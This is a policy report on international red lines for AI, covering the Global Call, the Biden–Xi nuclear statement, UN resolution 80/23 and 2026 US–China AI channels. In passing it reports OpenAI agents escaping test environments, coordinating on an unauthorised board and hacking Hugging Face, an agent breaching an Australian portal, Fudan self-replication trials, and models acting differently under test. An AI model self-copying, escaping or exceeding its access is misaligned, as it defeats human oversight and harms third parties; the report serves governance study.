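# Bans on Uses of AI as Precedents for Red Lines on Frontier Systems

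## What a red line is, and what it can forbid

Governments have agreed or enacted several prohibitions on artificial intelligence in recent years. In 2021 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their conduct and treating them better or worse for it. The European Union later banned social scoring in its AI Act. In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these rules forbid particular uses of AI by people or states, while the systems themselves remain lawful to build, sell and improve.

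Many scientists and some officials also want limits on frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They often cite the existing bans as proof that rival states can agree on such limits. The strength of that evidence depends on what the bans forbid.

A red line is a limit that the parties declare no one may cross in any circumstances. It differs from risk management, in which a regulator or a company weighs harm against benefit and asks for precautions. Under risk management, a company might have to test a model for dangerous knowledge of pathogens and add safeguards if it has any. A red line would forbid anyone to release a model that helps people build biological weapons, however useful the model is otherwise.

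### One model under four kinds of rule

Suppose a company trains a new frontier model that writes software as well as a good engineer. Given access to a few servers, the model can also copy its own weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) to another machine and start a second copy there. The company rents the model to a chain of hospitals and to an interior ministry.

A use-based prohibition forbids a purpose or application of AI but leaves the underlying system lawful. If legislators banned social scoring, for example, a ministry would break the rule by feeding citizens' records to a model and cutting benefits according to the scores. Hospitals could still use the same model to draft discharge letters. The great attraction of this approach is that nobody has to give up the useful applications. But the ban covers only the purposes that legislators thought to list.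 It is also hard to apply to decision support, where AI recommends and a person formally decides. If an official approves each score after four seconds, the ministry will argue that the official made the decision.

Now suppose that the model copies itself to a server outside the company during an internal test. The ban on social scoring would not apply, because nobody used the model for a forbidden purpose. A rule on behaviour, such as one that no system may copy itself without authorisation, would apply. Related unauthorised behaviour, which a list of forbidden uses would hardly have covered, has already happened. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) relays the account of the UN's scientific panel on AI, in which a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated through an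 unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Behaviour rules also have gaps. They can be enforced only after the system has misbehaved, which may be too late. A model cannot be bound by a treaty or fined, so the duty has to fall on the developer, and lawmakers must decide whether the developer is liable for every escape or only for those caused by its carelessness. If a disgruntled employee orders the model to copy itself, it is arguable whether the copying was unauthorised.

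A capability rule covers what a model can do when told to. BGR, a technology news site, described an older experiment in which researchers at Fudan University in China told two models to clone themselves. Over ten trials, Meta's model produced a separate, working replica in 50% of cases and Alibaba's in 90%. Both models would have violated a rule against the ability to self-copy. It is doubtful whether either broke a rule against unauthorised copying, because the researchers had told them to make the copies.

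Under a capability rule, the imagined company could not rent out the model even to the hospitals, although the model had harmed no one. That is a serious restriction, since copying files and starting programs is ordinary work for a software engineer and part of what customers pay for. The rule also depends heavily on testing. Evaluators who see a model copy itself have shown that it can, but failing to make it do so is weaker evidence that it cannot.

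Lawmakers could also step in before a model exists, by forbidding an activity such as training above a set amount of computation. A company would break that rule when it started the run, whatever it intended and whatever came out. The most drastic version is a halt to all frontier development, the demand in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A computation threshold is crude because it would stop a large, harmless model but miss a rival who got the same abilities as a banned model from a smaller run with better methods, or from further training of an existing model. Its advantage is that regulators can measure chips and electricity more easily than a company's intentions.

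Rules on training, capability and behaviour are all system-level limits. They govern whether anyone may train or release a system, what it may be able to do, and how it may behave. In practice, drafters mix them. Under OpenAI's safety framework, for example, if a model reaches a critical level of skill at cyberattack, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule uses a capability to trigger a limit on development. Because the limit lifts once the safeguards are good enough, it is closer to risk management than to a red line in the strict sense.

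### Legal force, exceptions and checking

States can announce the same prohibition as a political commitment, which is a public promise that creates no legal obligation, or as a legally binding instrument, which is a treaty, protocol or law that those it covers must obey.

A recent example of the weaker form is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government has published. The leaders of nine states, among them France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed it on 9 November 2026 together with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developers committed themselves to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. This is a meaningful promise about the systems themselves, but the declaration contains no list of prohibited systems or acts and no penalty, and neither the United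 States nor China signed. If one of the companies neglected its shutdown mechanism, the other signatories could do little under the declaration beyond complaining. Unlike a treaty, however, a declaration of this kind is open to companies.

Legal force alone is not enough either, because a party that suspects cheating needs verification, a way to check whether others are keeping the rule. The four kinds of rule differ considerably in how easily they can be verified. A very large training run occupies a data centre and draws a lot of power, which gives outsiders something to look for. To check a capability, evaluators need access to the model. Evidence of a behaviour is mostly in the developer's logs. Misuse inside a ministry may leave no trace visible to foreigners, because the same model runs on the same machines whether the ministry is scoring citizens or summarising their letters.

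Prohibitions may also contain carve-outs, which are exceptions, often for national security or defence. If the ban on social scoring exempted national security, the interior ministry could continue its project by handing it to the intelligence service. Such a ban may still protect people from their local council or employer, but it is a red line only for the actors and purposes it covers, and the exempt actors may be those with the strongest reasons to cross it.

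Anyone who wants to use an existing ban as a precedent needs to find out six things: whom it binds, which act it forbids, what legal force it has, what exceptions it allows, how anyone would detect a breach, and what the parties gave up by agreeing to it. People tend to skip the last question, but it matters a good deal, because a state that agrees not to do something it never planned to do has not shown that it would accept a limit on a technology it is spending heavily to develop.

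### From the Beijing statement to the Global Call

Scientists proposed system-level red lines before the diplomats took up the term. On 10 and 11 March 2024, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western researchers. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

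IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. No system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help. No system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines, since that would make those lines hard to check. None of the five prohibits a particular use of AI, as a ban on social scoring does. The signatories also wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability, and they put the burden of proof on developers. They spoke only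 for themselves, and the statement does not bind any state.

The best-known appeal came eighteen months later, on 22 September 2025, when the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level UN meeting in New York. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, and to make the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

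The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. By mid-2026 the list had grown to over 300 people and 90 organisations. Hinton, Bengio and Yao signed again, as did the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoğlu, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Some signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, work at the companies that any agreement would constrain. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not, and no government is on the list.

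The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on "AI uses or behaviors" too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They endorse no particular line and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats, but they give examples of each sort:

| Uses | "Behaviors" |
|---|---|
| Delegating nuclear launch or critical command decisions to AI | Uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
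| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Deploying systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Developing or deploying systems able to replicate or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation |
| Posing as a human without disclosure | Developing systems that no one can switch off at once if control is lost |
| Sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children | |
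| Mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts | |

The division between uses and behaviours is not clean. The organisers describe behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which is a description of capabilities, and most of the entries in the right-hand column forbid developing or releasing a system because of an ability it has. The entry on persuasion, listed under uses, applies only when a system has a certain capability and somebody uses the system to manipulate large populations. This matters in practice because a negotiator who agreed to a line on "self-replication" would need to know whether the Fudan result counts as a breach, and could not tell from the example.

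To show that agreement is possible, the organisers cite treaties on other dangers, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, the Mine Ban Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone. They also argue that AI red lines already exist, but hardly any of their examples both carry the authority of states and limit frontier systems themselves. The examples that states have adopted, namely the UNESCO recommendation, the EU's list of banned practices and the US–Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons, mostly forbid uses. The examples that apply to the system itself are a 2018 set of guidelines in which experts and civil society groups called for shutting down any system that escapes human control, the Beijing statement, and the pledge that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to name thresholds of intolerable risk.

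To enforce red lines, the organisers outline a treaty, national regulators that would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body for technical checks, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under their timetable, states would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva would define clear ones in July. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a ministerial statement would launch them. This was more modest than their headline, because even if everything had gone to plan, 2026 would have ended with talks about a treaty rather than a treaty in force.

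By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement, though the idea had gained support. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines with independent verification, as Arete News reported in *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). The same month a group of leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland released on 21 September. They want mandatory testing before release, and they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is closer to a system-level limit than most of what governments have signed, but crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting of states. As of 22 September, 21 countries and the European Commission supported the text, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch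 government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them.

The United States objects to more than the wording. At a Security Council meeting on frontier AI on 23 September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation recounts. In November, countries discussing autonomous weapons, one of the Call's examples, agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Later that month, a UN committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. That vote is weaker evidence than it may seem, because EconoTimes' *UN committee approves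 AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes a text about non-military AI and development, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, in effect set a later date on 23 November, when he asked governments in Barbados to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would be November 2027, almost eleven months after the Call's deadline, and his request did not mention prohibitions. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, so in his view they have yet to do either, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)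 reports.

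## Human control of nuclear launch: the 2024 Biden–Xi statement

The understanding between the United States and China on nuclear weapons looks the most encouraging of the examples in the Global Call, because the two countries lead the world in AI and trust each other very little. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the one-sentence understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024, alongside a summit of Pacific economies and nine weeks before Biden left office.

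### The wording

Each government published its own summary of the meeting, and the presidents signed nothing and issued no joint text. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

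The nuclear sentence does not mention artificial intelligence, but it appears in a paragraph about AI, so journalists reasonably read it as being about AI. Reuters' headline *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) is typical. Taken literally, the sentence would also rule out a launch by simple automatic machinery without AI. But it does not define human control or indicate where the decision begins and ends. It also only affirms a need, which is weaker than promising to do something or to refrain from it.

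China published two accounts of the meeting. The first, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), reports that the presidents "stressed" the need for human control, where the White House wrote "affirmed", and does not mention military AI. About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted a statement by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed" and includes a sentence on military AI that closely matches the American one. The initial differences were small. Both governments included the nuclear sentence almost word for word, though either could have left it out of its own summary, which suggests that officials had agreed on the wording beforehand.

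Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the readout would present the point "as an agreement" (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024), but the readout does not use that word. The Lima statement is a very loose political commitment, because the two leaders made it in conversation and their staffs wrote it down separately.

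### How the two sides got there

American interest in such a statement goes back at least to 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended that the United States state publicly that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It also recommended seeking the same commitment from Russia and China. Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023.

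Officials held those talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Earlier that month, a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to match the American position on nuclear weapons. The talks produced no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their access to technology. In July, China suspended separate arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

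China also declined to endorse the document from a September 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI. At Sullivan's briefing in Lima, a reporter described that document as a rule against using AI in nuclear launches and asked how Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese, but said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

The Chinese government has not explained the change either. One plausible reason is that the Lima sentence required very little of China. China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States and has long refused to discuss its details. A one-line affirmation disclosed nothing about how Chinese forces work, and Xi could give it to an outgoing president without appearing to join an American-led initiative. Still, the affirmation was a shift in what China was willing to state in public. According to the United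 States Institute of Peace (USIP), it was the first time China had made such a statement.

### What each side had already decided

Comparing the Lima statement with earlier policies can show whether it changed anyone's plans. The United States already had several policies that went further than the statement did.

The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022, committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made nearly the same commitment that summer in a joint paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both texts cover the information that reaches a leader and the steps that follow the order, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself.

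On 24 October 2024, three weeks before the Lima meeting, the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, with a framework that lists uses of AI forbidden to American agencies. One forbidden use is removing the human from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. This was an instruction to the government's own staff, and officials were responsible for carrying it out. It was a stricter rule than anything Biden told Xi, though a later president could withdraw it.

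In December 2024, after the Lima statement, Congress added its own in the defence authorisation act for 2025. Under the act, US policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the Lima statement, the provision concerns the reliability of weapons, the authenticity of orders and people's role in carrying them out. It carries no penalty.

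The United States therefore gave up nothing in Lima. It repeated the narrowest part of a policy that it had held for two years.

China's case is harder to judge because it had published no comparable policy. Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, and nothing in the public record suggests that China was planning to do so. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Such a force has little use for a machine that can fire within minutes. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a shift towards early-warning satellites and missiles ready to launch before an incoming strike lands. If that continues, Chinese commanders will value speed more, and the sentence that Xi endorsed could restrict them more than it did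 in 2024.

### From warning to launch

A nuclear launch is the last of a series of steps, and the word "decision" in the Lima statement refers to only one of them. Specialists call the whole system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The American system, which is the best documented, works roughly as follows.

Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. Officers then assess whether the attack is real, where it came from and where it is heading. If they think it may be real, they set up a conference at which military commanders brief the president and present options for a response. If the president decides to launch, he identifies himself with a code, and a command centre sends an encrypted order to submarines, bombers and missile silos. The crews check that the order is authentic and fire.

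| Step | What AI might do | Lima sentence | 2022 US policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Pick out a launch in satellite and radar data | Not covered | Human required where the action is critical |
| Assessment | Estimate whether the attack is real and what it threatens | Not covered | Human required where the action is critical |
| Advice | Draw up and rank options for a response | Not covered | Human required where the action is critical |
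| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Covered | Human required |
| Order | Check codes and route the message | Unclear | Human required where the action is critical |
| Execution | Prepare, fire and guide the missile | Unclear | Human required where the action is critical |

The two entries are "unclear" because of the missing definition. A computer that sent a launch order without a human decision would plainly breach the sentence. It is much less clear whether the sentence forbids a system that carries out a president's genuine order without a crew in the silo, since a human made the decision.

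The first three steps matter more, because armed forces have good reasons to use AI there. These steps require sorting large amounts of data quickly, and the forces are already working on that. In October 2024, a month before the Lima meeting, the commander of US nuclear forces said that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage". In March 2026 his successor said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, according to Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, fears that the added speed will weaken human oversight of key decisions and of the plans behind them. He also notes that some advocates want AI to help commanders, including the president, choose a response.

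The Lima statement allows an AI system to read the sensors, judge that an attack is under way and recommend a reply, which the president can then approve. It requires a human to make the decision, but does not require that person to have any independent basis for it. The broader American policy probably allows this too, so long as an officer remains involved at each critical point.

Two features of nuclear crises make that gap serious. The first is how little time leaders have to decide. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia or China and the United States, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast can arrive much sooner. Detection, assessment, the conference call and sending the order before the silos are hit all take up part of that time, so a president may have only a few minutes to choose. Faster analysis could in principle leave more time for the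 decision. But a commander who gets an answer sooner may also feel obliged to act sooner, particularly if the other side has the same tools.

The other is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when their own judgement or other evidence contradicts it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, applies this to nuclear command. A model's recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's opinion, so operators under pressure may rely on it too much. The analysis also points out that there is very little data for training or testing such a model, and that a system that does well in simulations may fail in real operations. An adversary might also tamper with the training data so that the system ignores certain threats, and operators might not discover the tampering until a crisis.

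Almost any alarm of a nuclear attack is false, however accurate the warning system. Suppose a system checks for an attack once a minute and wrongly reports an attack in one check in a million. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the system would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. No country has suffered a nuclear missile attack in the decades that such systems have existed. The people who receive an alarm therefore need the time and confidence to treat it as false.

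The best-known false alarm happened on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few and reported a malfunction. The system had in fact misread sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov's job was to assess warnings, and he had no authority to launch weapons. The Soviet leadership could therefore have replaced him with software without breaching a rule like the one Biden and Xi endorsed, because a human would still have made the final decision. That person would have received a false warning that five missiles were on their way.

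A breach of the rule would also be very hard to detect. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and the Lima statement doesn't provide for inspections, data exchange or notification. If China or the United States automated the decision to use nuclear weapons, the other would probably find out through a spy or a defector, or after a launch had taken place.

### Russia and the dead hand

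Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, took no part in the Lima statement. It also has Perimeter, the closest thing to an automatic launch system that any state is known to have built. The Soviet Union developed the system, often called the "dead hand", in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. By most accounts, leaders switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detect nuclear explosions on home territory and it loses contact with the high command, authority passes to a small crew in a bunker, who can launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Russian officers have said that it remains in service.

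Perimeter shows how much depends on the definitions that Biden and Xi left out. RSIS uses "AI" in this setting to mean systems trained on large datasets, not systems that follow rules written in advance. By that definition, Perimeter as designed contains no AI, so a ban on AI in launch decisions would not cover it. The Lima sentence, read literally, might cover it because the sentence does not mention AI. But on most readings, the crew in the bunker would count as human control. Even without a crew, a government could argue that the leader who switched the system on had made the decision in advance.

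### The General Assembly asks for more

A year after the Lima statement, six states without nuclear weapons tried to extend the principle of human control to the whole chain of nuclear command and control. Mexico led the effort and put forward a draft resolution with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) cites the Lima affirmation and urges other states to make similar ones. It goes considerably further than the affirmation by demanding human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems themselves, including those that contain AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish and implement policies to that effect and to declare that these systems "will not autonomously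 initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The preamble names dangers that the Lima affirmation leaves out, including distorted decision-making, shorter response times and automation bias. The resolution has no legal force, and reporting on national measures is voluntary.

The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. RSIS lists how the nuclear-armed states voted:

| Vote on resolution 80/23 | Nuclear-armed states |
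|---|---|
| In favour | None |
| Against | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstained | China, India, Pakistan |

France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states run their systems and what they disclose.

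The sponsors had already softened the draft to win these states over. Egypt voted for it but regretted that the text had lost "a considerable portion" of its ambition, and added that the nuclear-armed states had still not supported it, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland also supported the text but thought it did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons specifically. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained and asked for a better balance between risks and opportunities.

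The Trump administration's dislike of UN rules on AI explains part of the result, so the American vote should not be read as a rejection of human control. In the same session the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) that the American delegation warned of a path towards "a global governance regime". The administration's position does not explain why France and Britain also voted no. The resolution quotes with approval their own policy of human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. They were willing to declare that policy themselves, but did not want the Assembly to demand it of them in a text that also calls for the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

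The resolution is a useful test of how far the Lima consensus extends. Washington and Beijing had both accepted human control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither voted for the resolution, in which other states asked them to accept control over the surrounding systems as well and to publish how they would ensure it. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its following session, which opened in September 2026, so the sponsors can try again there.

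### Empty words or a first step

The statement is easy to criticise. It forbids something that neither side is known to have wanted, does not restrict the uses of AI that both have reason to pursue, and provides no way to check compliance. It did not clearly bind even the next American president. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether there was any assurance that Donald Trump would implement it.

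Sullivan defended the statement's simple principle as a good place to begin. He saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He avoided predicting further steps. On this view, what the statement said matters less than that Chinese officials discussed nuclear risk with Americans at all, four months after suspending arms control talks with the United States.

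The record since then gives this argument some support. Trump and Xi took up the subject of military AI again in 2026, although they might have done so without Lima. Others have also used the sentence as a reference. The General Assembly quoted it within thirteen months. Ballawar's *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (2026) describes a statement that India, which had abstained on the resolution, made in 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. That statement also puts human judgement at the core of nuclear decisions. A government that wanted to automate its launch decision would now have to contradict a public position of its own or of its rivals. Officials who opposed the plan could quote their leader's words against it.

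The commitment to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is worth having, and it required almost no concessions from either side. But neither president agreed to keep any AI model out of nuclear command, to test one before connecting it, or to forgo an ability that the other side might acquire. Under the statement, the armed forces of both countries can still use their most capable models in every step leading up to the decision.

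## Human involvement in military action: the Trump–Xi understandings of 2026

Donald Trump returned to office two months after the Lima statement, and he is not known to have repeated or withdrawn its sentence on nuclear weapons. He and Xi met three times in 2026. After the third meeting, Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an agreement that sounds much broader than Biden's, because it covers military decisions in general. Two months earlier, the two governments had also agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI.

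### Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. People had expected some result on AI safety, among other subjects, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists hosted by Stanford University. The main political result was a promise to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase used in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with making the handling of AI more pragmatic. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the new phrase more skeptically, as an attempt by Xi to prolong the trade truce and buy time.

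No commitment on military AI is known to have come out of Beijing. Formal talks on AI began four months later, as part of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats.

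Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own account, as with the Lima statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese account is almost the same but has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI".

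Trump prefers to call artificial intelligence of any kind "super intelligence", a term researchers use only for systems far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The discrepancy is small, but it shows that the White House may describe something as agreed when Beijing does not act as if it were.

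### The incident channel

Neither government has published a definition of an incident, and their announcements of the channel do not name an agency to run it. Economic officials negotiated the channel, with Bessent leading for the United States. The Treasury does not test frontier models or command troops, so in an emergency its staff would depend on AI companies, intelligence agencies and the Pentagon for the facts.

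It is also unclear whether the channel works yet. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue. The launch does not show that the channel works, and neither government is known to have sent a warning through it.

Suppose an American company is testing an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent escapes and starts breaking into a Chinese electricity company's computers. The company's engineers would see an attack coming from American servers and might well conclude that the US government had ordered it. Their government might then retaliate. With a channel between the two governments, an American official could call to explain that the agent had escaped and that nobody had ordered the attack, and could pass on technical details to help block it.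 The Chinese could ask the Americans to shut down the servers running the agent. Agents have already crossed borders in this way. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026.

The problem here comes from the system's own behaviour, since nobody chose to use it against the electricity company. This makes the channel unusual among the undertakings between the two countries, because the others concern what people do with AI. The two governments agreed to be able to talk about an escape, but neither promised to prevent one or to stop developing a model that had escaped.

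Even so, the channel could make a limit easier to negotiate. Officials who use it will have to decide which events warrant a call, and negotiators would face much the same question if they wanted to forbid some of those events. A record of real incidents would also be more useful to negotiators than hypothetical cases.

Most specialists who have commented publicly favour the channel, with modest hopes. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get used to talking before a crisis comes. At an event reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the two sides start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, including those already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later. He thought official backing from Beijing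 mattered even if the first talks achieved little. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted the two sides to compare methods as well, such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. He argued that such exchanges could make AI safer without binding either country to restraint.

At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was more doubtful about going further. Asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, he answered, "The short answer is no." He thought the two governments see the risks too differently and lack the data such negotiations require. He considered standards and guidelines more realistic.

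Officials might also not use the channel when it mattered. A government that reports an escape reveals something about its companies' best models and their security. If its own armed forces had been running the agent, it might prefer to deny everything. Even if one government called, the other might not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

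At the September summit, the two sides took a separate step on that problem by agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The report quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the military contacts and crisis arrangements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". It also notes that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

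### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump told NBC that they both wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed and would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress AI.

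Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the next day, which Reuters reported in a story carried as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted the military understanding among the major achievements of the trip and described it in three ways:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be allowed to be "autonomous for major military actions".
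- A human should be involved before either country launches a "major military operation".

The first of these three rules applies to every military decision that an AI system makes, however small. The second applies only to major actions, and the third only to the launch of a major operation. A government could therefore follow the third rule while breaking the first in hundreds of smaller decisions a day.

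No written text from the White House or the Chinese government is known to contain any of the three. Reuters relied on the interview and cited no document. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's report of the meeting, does not mention military decisions. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

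Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's account, since someone who wants AI always to be under human control presumably wants that in war too. But Xinhua presents the remark as Xi's own view, not as something the leaders agreed. They may have agreed on military decisions and Beijing chose not to publicise it. Or Xi may have spoken in general terms and Bessent reported this as something firmer. The disagreement over "SI" in September is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

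| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Nearly identical sentences published by both governments | Television interview with the US Treasury secretary |
| Subject | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions by AI, or major military actions |
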